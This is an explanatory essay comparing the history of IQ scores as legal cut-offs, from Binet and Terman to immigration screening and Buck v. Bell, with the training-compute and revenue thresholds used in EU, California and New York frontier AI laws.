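# When measurement instruments become legal thresholds: intelligence tests and AI capability regulation

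## What it means to turn a measurement into a legal threshold

A legal threshold is a value on a measured scale at which a law or official rule attaches a consequence. Such thresholds are common in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites US banks, which face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve once they hold $250 billion in assets, and children's products, whose accessible parts may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead.

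Some scales were used in research or diagnosis before any law relied on them. French psychologists built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Within a generation, officials were using test scores in decisions about schooling, sterilisation and military service, and US courts later used them in deciding whom a state may execute. The law of artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to develop in a similar way. Engineers count the arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model to plan the work and predict the result. The European Union and some US states now use that count to decide which developers have extra safety duties, and some proposals would also base duties on a model's test scores.

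### Construct, instrument, cut-off and consequence

A rule based on a score has four parts. The *construct* is the property someone wants to measure, such as intelligence or dangerous capability. The *instrument* is the procedure that produces a number. For an intelligence test, it consists of the questions, the scoring rules and the *norms*, which are the scores of a reference sample that testers compare each new result with. The *cut-off* is the number at which treatment changes, which the glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) calls a "cut score". The *consequence* is what happens to the person or company on one side of the cut-off.

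In Arizona's death-penalty law the construct is general intellectual functioning, the instrument is an IQ test, the main cut-off is 70, and the consequence for a defendant who scores low enough, and meets the law's other conditions, is that no court may impose a death sentence. In the EU's AI Act the construct is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The instrument is a count of training operations and the cut-off is 10²⁵. The consequence is a set of safety duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's power to impose those fines took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine…*

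It is useful to distinguish the construct, the test, the cut-off and the consequence because different people control them. Psychologists argue about the construct, publishers own and revise the tests, and legislators choose the cut-off and the consequence. A legislature can move its cut-off from 70 to 75 without any change to the test, and publishers don't need its approval to replace every question.

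The instruments also differ in how directly they measure the construct. People taking an intelligence test at least have to think, whereas training operations can be counted without observing what the model can do. The count is a *proxy*, a quantity that regulators measure in place of the construct because it is easier to observe. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that more computation tends to go with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They describe computation as a very crude proxy for risk, since each of these relationships is only approximate.

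### Why error matters more in law than in research

Researchers can tolerate more error in individual test scores than courts can. Suppose chance shifts each child's score by about five points, up or down. A researcher comparing two teaching methods averages the scores of 400 children per group. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, leaving each average off by about 5/√400, or a quarter of a point. (Errors that push every score in the same direction do not cancel, so they remain a problem for research.) A judge is deciding about one defendant, so averaging across people cannot reduce the error. No single examinee is completely consistent, according to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and group averages carry a little error too. But while a small error in an average makes a research finding slightly wrong,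 a small error in a score near a legal cut-off can put a person on the wrong side of it.

Testing specialists distinguish two kinds of error. A *false positive* is someone who meets the standard on the test but does not belong in the group, and a *false negative* is someone who belongs in the group but does not meet the standard. In Arizona, a false negative is a person with an intellectual disability who scores too high and stays eligible for execution. For an AI threshold, a false negative is a dangerous model that the legal duties don't cover, and a false positive is a harmless model whose developer must still comply with them.

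### The IQ scale

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) described his task narrowly, as judging whether a child brought to him was normal or behind at that time. According to Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing*, French schools were already sorting children into regular and special schools, and Binet thought their methods arbitrary and open to bias. He and his colleague Théodore Simon gave children graded tasks, such as naming the difference between wood and glass. This work led to the concept of *mental age*. A child who does about as well as the typical eight-year-old has a mental age of eight, regardless of the child's actual age.

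A gap in years is hard to interpret, though. A lag of two years is far more serious at five than at ten. The German psychologist William Stern, whose book *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* he completed in 1912, proposed dividing instead of subtracting:

IQ = mental age / chronological age

The five-year-old with a mental age of three scores 0.6, and the ten-year-old with a mental age of eight scores 0.8. Later testers multiplied the score by 100 to remove the decimal point. Stern had a more ambitious aim than Binet, who assessed a child's present state. In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, Stern explained that he wanted a kind of intellectual constant, a figure that would stay the same as a child grew.

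The ratio fails for adults. Mental age stops climbing at some point and birthdays do not, so a fifty-year-old who performs like a typical twenty-five-year-old would come out with an IQ of 50, which is absurd. In 1939 the American psychologist David Wechsler dropped the ratio and compared each person with others of the same age. Warne (2026), in *The Past and Future of IQ Tests*, notes that every professional IQ test now uses this *deviation score*:

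IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

Here *x* is the person's raw score, *m* is the average raw score of the norm sample at that age, and *s* is the sample's standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If people of a given age average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, someone who scores 30 is two standard deviations below average, and the formula gives 100 − 30 = 70. When scores follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 2.3% of people score below 70.

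An IQ of 70 is a position in a ranking, not an amount of intelligence. Warne, who works for a test company and thinks well of the tests, insists that the score is different from the capacity behind it. A legislator who sets an IQ cut-off is therefore choosing a share of the population. On the bell curve, about 23 people in every thousand fall below 70 and about 48 fall below 75, so raising the cut-off from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the number of people the rule could reach.

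### Counting training operations

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 A100s one week.

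Developers can estimate the total before they start. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and then adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers inside it that training changes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain where the standard formula comes from. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

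training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the threshold of 10²⁶ in US state laws such as California's. It is close to a real case, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates within 30%. A 30% error would not move the example model across either threshold, but it could move a model at 9 × 10²⁴ across the EU's.

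The count of training operations depends on rules about what to include. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would then come to 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below the EU threshold. The rules must also define which work counts as training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the first and largest stage, partly because in 2024 the later stages usually added around 1%. The Commission's broader rule includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 go into the total. This rule requires much more record-keeping, but it looks better suited to current practice, as Erben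 and colleagues found that the boundary between the first stage and the rest had already blurred by 2025.

### Testing what a model can do

A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, often in a dangerous domain. It starts with a *task set*, such as 200 pieces of software that each have a hidden security flaw for the model to find. The *score* is usually the share of tasks the model completes, so finding 130 flaws would score 65%. The *pass mark* is the score at which somebody has to act. The term is a little odd here, since passing a hacking test brings the model's developer more obligations.

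A score of 65% describes performance on a defined set of tasks, regardless of how other models did. Specialists call this a criterion-referenced score. An IQ of 70, by contrast, is norm-referenced, meaning that it places a person relative to other people without showing which problems that person can solve. The pass mark on a hacking test therefore needs a separate argument connecting 65% on these 200 tasks to harm outside the test.

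The score also depends on how hard the testers try. More attempts, better tools or extra training can all raise it, and Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators use such enhancements to draw out everything the model can do. So two competent teams could report different scores for the same model. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expected that outside evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first.

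### Definition, presumption and screening prompt

Cut-offs also differ in their legal effect. A cut-off can define whom a rule covers, raise a presumption that the other side may rebut, or only prompt a closer look. The Arizona State Legislature's *13-753. Mental evaluations of capital defendants; hearing; appeal; definitions* uses cut-offs in all three ways on a single scale.

When Arizona prosecutors seek the death penalty, the court has a psychologist test the defendant's IQ unless the defendant objects. If the score is 75 or lower, the court must bring in more experts and hold a hearing. This happened in *Roosevelt Arthur Williams v. State of Arizona* after a first score under 75, and the judge then found "significantly subaverage" functioning, based partly on two valid scores, 68 and 70. Arizona defines that term as an IQ of 70 or lower, and the court must take the test's margin of error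 into account. The defendant must also show impaired everyday functioning and that the disability began before age 18. If the score is 65 or lower, the court presumes intellectual disability unless the state rebuts the presumption with evidence. The law firm Osborn Maledon's case summary, *State v. Arellano* (2006), describes two defendants who established the presumption before any hearing by submitting expert reports of scores below 65.

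AI law has examples of each. The 10²⁶ threshold in US state laws is definitional, since it determines which models count as "frontier" models. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption that a model above it has high-impact capabilities, but the developer may contest the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A lower EU threshold, 10²³, helps to identify which models are "general-purpose" at all. It is even less binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that it is not an absolute rule.

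Heim and Koessler would use compute mainly to screen for models that need capability evaluations, and Bommasani and colleagues tend to agree. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible requirements, and that burdensome or irreversible ones should wait for a better measure. That seems right, but follow-up evaluation can correct only false positives, because cases the screen misses never reach it. This is a good reason for Arizona to screen at an IQ of 75 when its definition of intellectual disability stops at 70. By the same logic, a compute screen should be set well below the level at which anyone expects real danger.

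### Why legislators like numbers

A large part of the appeal of a compute threshold is that developers can predict which duties will apply to them. A developer can estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens before buying any chips. A capability evaluation can be run only once the model exists, which is too late for any rule about how to train it. When the Commission chose a compute figure for general-purpose models, it wanted something "straightforward for providers to estimate", a phrase quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

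Numerical thresholds are also easy to administer. Regulators can exclude most models without examining them, and most small developers stay below the threshold because they can't afford enough computation to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million in 2024, and of 10²⁶ at about $70 million.

A legal threshold is less neutral than it looks, because someone has to choose the test and the cut-off. Binet objected that the outcome of the old sorting of schoolchildren depended on who did the sorting. A fixed test with a fixed cut-off takes much of that discretion away from the examiner, but whoever chooses them still has it. The Commission first proposed 10²² operations for general-purpose models and raised the figure tenfold after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*,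 while conceding that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". California legislators passed a bill that set the line at $100 million of training cost, but the governor vetoed it. Neither the compute scale nor the IQ scale has a natural place for the line. The bell curve is smooth at 70, and people who score 69 and 71 are very much alike, though a statute may treat them differently.

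## How intelligence tests became triggers for official decisions

In October 1904 the French education minister appointed a commission on the schooling of children whom officials called "defective". The commission decided that no school should move a child into a special class without an examination showing that the child could not profit from ordinary lessons, but it did not decide how to conduct the examination. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the English edition of their papers, Binet and Simon (1916) present their 1905 scale as a guide for the people who would have to conduct it. Officials had therefore decided what the examination would be used for before they had a test, and the same order of events recurs in the American history.

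Binet and Simon had good reason to want a test. Doctors graded children as idiots, imbeciles or *débiles* (the mildest grade), and they disagreed constantly. One asylum physician described a child who arrived with four certificates, each giving a different label: imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. Binet and Simon also worried about how a mistake would harm the child. They wrote that membership of a special class could "never be a mark of distinction", and they wanted to keep it off the record of any child who did not belong there.

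### Binet's limits on the score

In the 1905 paper, Binet declined to explain why a child was behind or to predict whether the child would catch up. He also denied that the scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid against one another as lengths can. The scale produced a ranking, which he considered as good as a measure for practical purposes.

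The examination lasted twenty minutes at most, and Binet wanted examiners to combine it with a medical examination and a check of school knowledge. He expected some parents to exaggerate what their child understood so that he could stay in the ordinary school. Others might coach their child to fail because an institution offered free board and lodging.

Mental age depended on a scoring convention. The 1908 version of the scale sorted its questions by age, and a child's level was the highest age at which he passed every question but one. Binet and Simon found this too strict, so they added a year for every five questions passed beyond that level. In their example, nine-year-old Jean misses two of the nine-year questions and two of the ten-year ones. The first rule gives him a mental age of eight, a year behind, but the bonus raises it to nine, which is normal. Binet and Simon warned that any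 such rule was arbitrary and that another would have given quite different results.

In 1909 Binet attacked the belief that intelligence is a fixed quantity, calling it a "brutal pessimism" in a passage that Today in Science History reprints. The Hechinger Report's *Even the father of IQ tests* quotes his complaint that teachers lose interest in pupils of low intelligence. But Binet did not oppose official testing. Town (1912), in *The Binet-Simon Scale and the Psychologist*, listed four practical uses that he had proposed for the scale, including one in courts of law. Binet insisted that a trained examiner interpret the answers.

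### Goddard and the word "feeble-minded"

Henry Goddard directed research at the Vineland Training School, a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities. He heard about the tests on a trip to Europe in 1908. When he first read the version with questions grouped by age, he thought it "too easy, too simple" and put it aside for some weeks. Then he tried it on Vineland's children and found that it sorted them much as the staff already did.

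In 1910 Goddard published a summary that cut Binet and Simon's 90 pages to 16. He did not publish a full translation until 1916, by which time his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of the summary and 88,000 record blanks. Most American users therefore learned the questions without the commentary. Clara Harrison Town, a psychologist at an Illinois state institution, pointed out in 1912 that they had missed the paragraphs in which Binet and Simon denied that the scale worked like an automatic weighing machine. She expected "wholesale use of the Scale in an unscientific manner".

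American statutes had already put the term "feeble-minded" into the names of practically all the institutions for people with mental disabilities, as Rogers (1910) noted in *The New Classification (Tentative) of the Feeble-Minded*, an editorial in the journal of the specialists who ran them. Because the term covered every grade of disability, the specialists needed a new name for the mildest grade, and Goddard coined "moron", from the Greek for foolish. The grades were based on mental age, and an American translation of Binet and Simon's *A Method of Measuring the Development* gives the same bands: one or two years for an idiot, three to seven for an imbecile, and eight to twelve for a moron.

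This classification rested on Goddard's examination of 400 children at Vineland and another psychologist's examination of 150 in Minnesota. Staff in both places were satisfied with the results, which is decent evidence that the test could reproduce their own sorting of children who already lived in institutions. It is much weaker evidence about where feeble-mindedness ends among people outside institutions, many of whom fell within the new top band. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, welcomed this effect, writing in *The Uses of Intelligence Tests* (1916) that the tests were "rapidly extending our conception" of feeble-mindedness to milder cases that physicians had overlooked. Statutes on feeble-minded people could now apply to more of the population, although no legislature had voted to widen the category.

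### Ellis Island

Federal immigration law had barred feeble-minded people since 1907 but had no definition that inspectors could readily apply. The doctors at Ellis Island lacked enough time, space and interpreters. *Scientific Medical Inspection At Ellis Island* (GG Archives, 1912) reports that they still certified 209 "mental defectives" in fiscal year 1911, and describes a trial there of a method based on Binet's.

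Goddard's staff spent two and a half months on the island in 1913. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) reports that government doctors first removed everyone they recognised as defective, and the Vineland psychologists then removed the obviously intelligent. The psychologists chose 152 people from the remaining "average immigrants" (35 Jewish, 22 Hungarian, 50 Italian and 45 Russian) and later excluded eight children. They gave most of the tests through interpreters.

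In one group of 30, 25 people (83%) scored as feeble-minded on the Binet scale. (The Survey calls this group Russian, but it appears to be the Jewish group, which had 30 people once five children were excluded. Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island* gives 87% for the Russians.) Goddard found the result hard to accept. He built an easier scale from the questions that at least 75% of the immigrants had passed, and more than 40% of the Jewish group failed that too. He called the proportion startling, but thought the easier scale too lenient for future citizens. One question he had discarded asked people to define common objects. Sixty per cent had described a horse or a table only by its use, which Goddard took as a sign of low intelligence.

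The test placed 83% of an apparently ordinary group in the lowest few per cent of humanity, probably because the scale did not fit the people taking it. Its age levels came from testing schoolchildren, but these were adults who had just crossed an ocean, many with little schooling, answering a stranger through an interpreter. Goddard defended the result, arguing that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity".

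He did not offer the figures as an estimate for all immigrants. But the experiment helped persuade the government's doctors, according to The Survey, and deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914 compared with the preceding five years. Vineland later tried to trace fifty of the immigrants. It found two and heard from three others, and all five were apparently doing well.

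### Terman's line at 70

Terman's revision of Binet's scale, the Stanford-Binet, came out in 1916 and became the standard American test. An examination took less than an hour, and Terman wanted one for every child who was failing at school or in danger of failing. He also predicted that tests would soon bring tens of thousands of people with mild disabilities under the "surveillance and protection of society", and that this would result in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness".

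A year later, Terman wrote much more carefully about diagnosis. *The Binet Scale and the Diagnosis of Feeble-Mindedness* (Terman, 1917) separated two meanings of feeble-mindedness. A person could be "socially feeble", meaning unable to manage in the world, or "intellectually feeble", meaning below some point on a scale. The first depended on health, looks, family money and the state of the labour market, so he thought it useless as a scientific concept. The second needed a cut-off, whose position was "purely a matter for arbitrary agreement". He suggested an IQ of 70 or below. Arizona's death-penalty law also uses 70 as its main figure, but Terman was using the old ratio of mental age to actual age, so the two scores are not the same measurement.

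Terman proposed classing adults as feeble-minded if their mental age was below 11, where others had used 12. A colleague had tested 154 unemployed migrant workers, of whom 13 scored below 11 and 29 below 12, so a cut-off of 12 would have more than doubled the number classed as feeble-minded. Terman chose 11 because a higher cut-off would include too many people who were coping perfectly well. He did not want to go much lower either, because he thought the public's idea of feeble-mindedness was too narrow and hoped the tests would widen it.

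Terman denied that any responsible psychologist applied such a line mechanically, and he wanted only people with training equivalent to a doctorate to make real diagnoses. He was cautious about individual cases but had few doubts about the population as a whole. He reported that at least a quarter of criminals were mentally weak, and he thought hardly anyone would dispute that every feeble-minded woman was "a potential prostitute".

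### The Army tests

Psychologists gained a far larger sponsor when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. That month, they formed a committee at the request of the National Research Council's chairman (official *Report of the Psychology Committee*). Robert Yerkes led the committee, which had to work out how to place recruits in jobs that suited their abilities (*From the US Military to American Prisons*). A group of leading psychologists met at Vineland and quickly wrote Army Alpha, a group test for men who could read (Robinson, 2025, *The Origins and Consequences of Mental Testing in the U.S. Military*). Another test, Army Beta, was for men who could not read.

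Binet's method needed one trained examiner for each child, while the Army could test a roomful of men at once. New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests* reconstructs a session of the Beta test, in which an examiner and a demonstrator stood at the front while orderlies watched for cheating. In one part, the examiner pointed to a drawing of a hand with a finger missing and said "Fix it", and the demonstrator drew the finger. The recruits then had three minutes to complete a page of pictures. Men who failed Beta were supposed to get an individual examination.

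Examiners had tested about 140,000 soldiers by 27 April 1918 and 600,000 by 1 July, or roughly 7,000 a day between those dates. The total eventually reached about 1.7 million.

The direct consequences of testing were modest. The programme's official announcement, made after trials on some 80,000 men, had described about 2% of drafted men as "menaces or nuisances" because of their mental development. But of the first 600,000 men, the psychologists recommended only about 1,500 (0.25%) for discharge and about 3,000 (0.5%) for service units or development battalions. Those recommendations went to psychiatrists and officers, who made the decisions. The other men's scores went to the personnel officer at each camp.

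The usefulness of the scores is still disputed. Warne argues that they predicted success in training and correlated with rank, and he considers this solid early evidence that the tests measured something real. The correlation with rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, lists the selection of officers among the uses of mass testing. If high scores helped men become officers, officers would have high scores whatever the test measured. The Army was unimpressed. Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* recounts that the Army dropped the programme soon after the war but gave a medal to Walter Dill Scott, whose separate committee had developed rating scales for choosing officers.

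Yerkes, by contrast, hoped that the war's "lesson in human engineering" would pass into civil institutions (quoted in *Psychologists and the War*, 2017).

### Brigham and the Immigration Act of 1924

The Army's records also contained each man's country of birth. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the testing programme, used them to compare nationalities in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). In the foreword, Yerkes promised readers "not theories or opinions but facts" (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society).

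Brigham sorted European immigrants into three supposed races and ranked "Nordics" first, "Alpines" second and "Mediterraneans" last. But immigrants' scores also rose with the number of years they had lived in the United States, according to Nautilus' *The Creator of the SAT Was an Infamous Eugenicist*. This pattern was stronger and should have made him doubt his ranking. The obvious explanation is that people who stay longer do better on American tests because they learn more English and become more familiar with American life. Brigham concluded instead that the later arrivals came from inferior stock. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this reasoning in an article excerpted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. The Black educator Horace Mann Bond reviewed Brigham's book in 1924 and wrote that such tests had in many cases "degenerated into funds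 for propaganda", as quoted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*.

Brigham retracted his conclusions in a 1930 journal article, writing that existing tests could not support comparisons of national and racial groups and that his own study was "without foundation". His two main reasons were that the parts of the Army tests did not together measure any one thing, and that a test in English was unfair to people who had grown up speaking another language. By then the Immigration Act of 1924 had been in force for years. It limited each European country's yearly quota to 2% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern European immigrants had arrived.

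Historians and psychologists disagree about whether the tests helped produce that law. Leon Kamin argued in *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974) that they did, and Stephen Jay Gould claimed in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that the congressional debates continually invoked the Army data. Akbay also counts the Act among the social harms of mass testing. One route of influence was Harry Laughlin, a eugenicist who advised the House immigration committee. Observational Epidemiology's *From Wikipedia* (2014), a blog post that reproduces an encyclopedia entry, reports that he used Brigham's book effectively in the debates.

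Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the legislative record in "Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924" (1983) and found very little about testing. Test results came up once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, when a speaker criticized them and no one replied. The committee hearings discussed them briefly. No leading tester gave evidence, and the Act does not mention tests.

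Snyderman and Herrnstein have the stronger case about what Congress discussed, since a count of the record is hard to reconcile with Gould's claim that the tests came up "continually". The record doesn't include what legislators had read or what their voters believed, so the tests may still have had an indirect influence. The timing makes a large influence less likely, however. Congress had already passed national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book, and Laughlin's best-known evidence, from 1922, was a count of immigrants in asylums and prisons. The tests probably gave scientific respectability to a policy that would have passed without them. They were more closely tied to decisions at Ellis Island, because inspectors there had to decide whether a particular person was feeble-minded.

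### Sterilisation and *Buck v. Bell*

Sterilisation laws are older than American intelligence testing. Indiana passed the first in 1907, the year before Goddard heard of Binet's work. Virginia's 1924 law let the heads of state institutions seek the sterilisation of inmates who had hereditary insanity, epilepsy, idiocy, imbecility or feeble-mindedness and were likely to have "socially inadequate offspring". The law did not specify a mental age or IQ.

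The state chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in its Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, for a test case. Her foster family had sent her there after she became pregnant. She scored a mental age of nine on the Stanford-Binet, and her mother Emma, an inmate of the same institution, scored just under eight. The state also had to argue that Carrie's condition was hereditary, so it used her daughter Vivian as evidence. A social worker testified that Vivian, who was about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal".

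The US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", but his opinion cites no scores. Carrie fell in Goddard's "moron" band, above "imbecile", and her daughter Vivian was a baby, too young to be given a meaningful mental age. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, before she died at the age of eight.

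US states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws, about 20,000 of them in California. It is hard to say how many of those operations depended on a test score. Many of the people were psychiatric patients, who were eligible because they had been diagnosed with a mental illness. For those whom officials called feeble-minded, the file often included a mental age, along with reports on their relatives, their poverty and, especially for women, their sexual conduct. Carrie Buck's case included all of these, and she became pregnant before she was tested.

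The scores probably mattered most in determining who could come before a sterilisation board. By Terman's own account, physicians using the older methods of diagnosis missed most of the mildest cases. A band that ran up to a mental age of twelve made many of them eligible for commitment, which exposed them to the sterilisation laws. In Buck's case, the score also added precision to a judgement that others had already made on other grounds.

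### Conditions that recur

In each of these episodes, officials needed to sort people before they had a test to do it with. French schools had to fill their special classes, inspectors had to apply a word in the immigration law, and the Army had to place recruits. In American schools, Terman calculated that more than a tenth of the $400 million the country spent on teaching each year went to repeating lessons that children had failed to learn, and he offered the tests as the remedy.

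The procedure was also cheap and looked the same everywhere. A school needed a pamphlet, some record blanks and an hour per child, and after 1917 it could test a whole room at once, as the Army did. The trained examiner Binet required was the expensive part, so users were most tempted to do without one.

Official sponsors gave intelligence test scores authority, and psychologists had reasons to cooperate. Akbay describes the social pressure on the young discipline to be useful and quotes Terman's 1924 boast that tests had "brought psychology down from the clouds". *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*, from Facing History & Ourselves, quotes the psychologist Fred Kuhlmann as saying that by that year intelligence tests were determining "the fate of thousands of human beings every year".

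Many people objected, but none of them was responsible for preventing misuse of the tests. Rogers's 1910 editorial welcomed the new classification but warned that charlatans might exploit the tests in court. Town could only hope that readers would go back to Binet's originals, and Boas and Bond were writing for magazines. The Army did stop testing, but as a user that no longer wanted the tests, and its decision bound nobody else. The Supreme Court could have stopped Virginia from sterilizing Buck in 1927, but her lawyer had called no witnesses at her trial, so the justices had no expert evidence against the mental ages in the file.

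## How computing counts and capability tests entered AI law

American statutes used the word "feeble-minded" before inspectors had a workable test for it. AI legislators began in a similar position. They wanted to impose duties on the few companies building the most powerful models, usually called *frontier models*, but had no agreed way to identify them. Most settled on training compute, and most of those in the United States set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

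These are the main numerical thresholds in December 2026:

| Instrument | Number | Consequence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which brings testing and risk-reduction duties | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ operations, for models that generate language, images or video | Indication that a model is general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties | Guidance only |
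| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; penalties up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for large developers | Much the same as California's | Amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
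| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ operations, with tiers for revenue and AI spending | Reports for all; audits and outside verification for the higher tiers | Bill, since revised |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

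### How 10²⁶ travelled

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, how they protected the finished models against theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models counted. Until then, the rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

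The order contained no explanation of either number. The 10²⁶ figure was probably chosen because it was just above what existing models had used. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would apply only to a later generation of models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule with the same figure, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

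By then, California state senator Scott Wiener had already proposed the same threshold in SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. He justified 10²⁶ operations on the grounds that it matched the federal order. An early version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. That clause came closer to what legislators cared about, but it would have required developers to predict benchmark results before training. Amendments replaced it with a requirement that the computation also cost more than $100 million, to reassure startups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, which implies that the cost condition was stricter than the compute threshold and that the bill would not have covered a model just over 10²⁶ operations.

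Under SB 1047, developers of models above these thresholds would have had to build in the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection applies to any use of size as a proxy for danger, wherever the cut-off is set.

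A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no cost condition but keeps the proxy he had criticised, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The consequences of crossing it are much lighter. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift among state bills after the SB 1047 controversy, towards transparency and away from liability. A crude threshold is easier to defend when crossing it means publishing documents, a position close to Heim and Koessler's.

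The law's findings show how legislators dealt with the governor's earlier objection. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, includes a finding that the state should follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In another finding, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. It therefore accepted that the threshold could miss dangerous models. The findings don't explain why the threshold is 10²⁶ rather than, say, 3 × 10²⁵.

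SB 53's threshold appears to come from Biden's order, since both count "integer or floating-point operations". California's count is broader, covering the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. A company that starts with a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage would qualify alone.

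New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, much like those in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York and California to have a common standard, so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. They did so in March 2026, removing the cost threshold but keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

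A 2025 bill in Congress for a federal evaluation programme also used the 10²⁶ figure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the threshold was deliberately set high to cover frontier models but not routine commercial AI. That aim makes sense, and copying the figure helps developers, who can do one calculation for several jurisdictions. But agreement among these laws is weak evidence that 10²⁶ is the right threshold, because they did not arrive at it independently. Terman admitted that his own IQ cut-off of 70 was arbitrary.

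### The $500 million condition

California and New York also have a revenue threshold, which for many companies matters more than the first threshold. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to train one, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws apply the revenue test only to the large category.

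Suppose a company with revenue of $300 million trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California requires it to publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, including the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish summaries of its risk assessments, and it does not face the law's civil penalties, which cover only large frontier developers. If its revenue rises to $501 million, all three apply the following year, even if the model has not changed.

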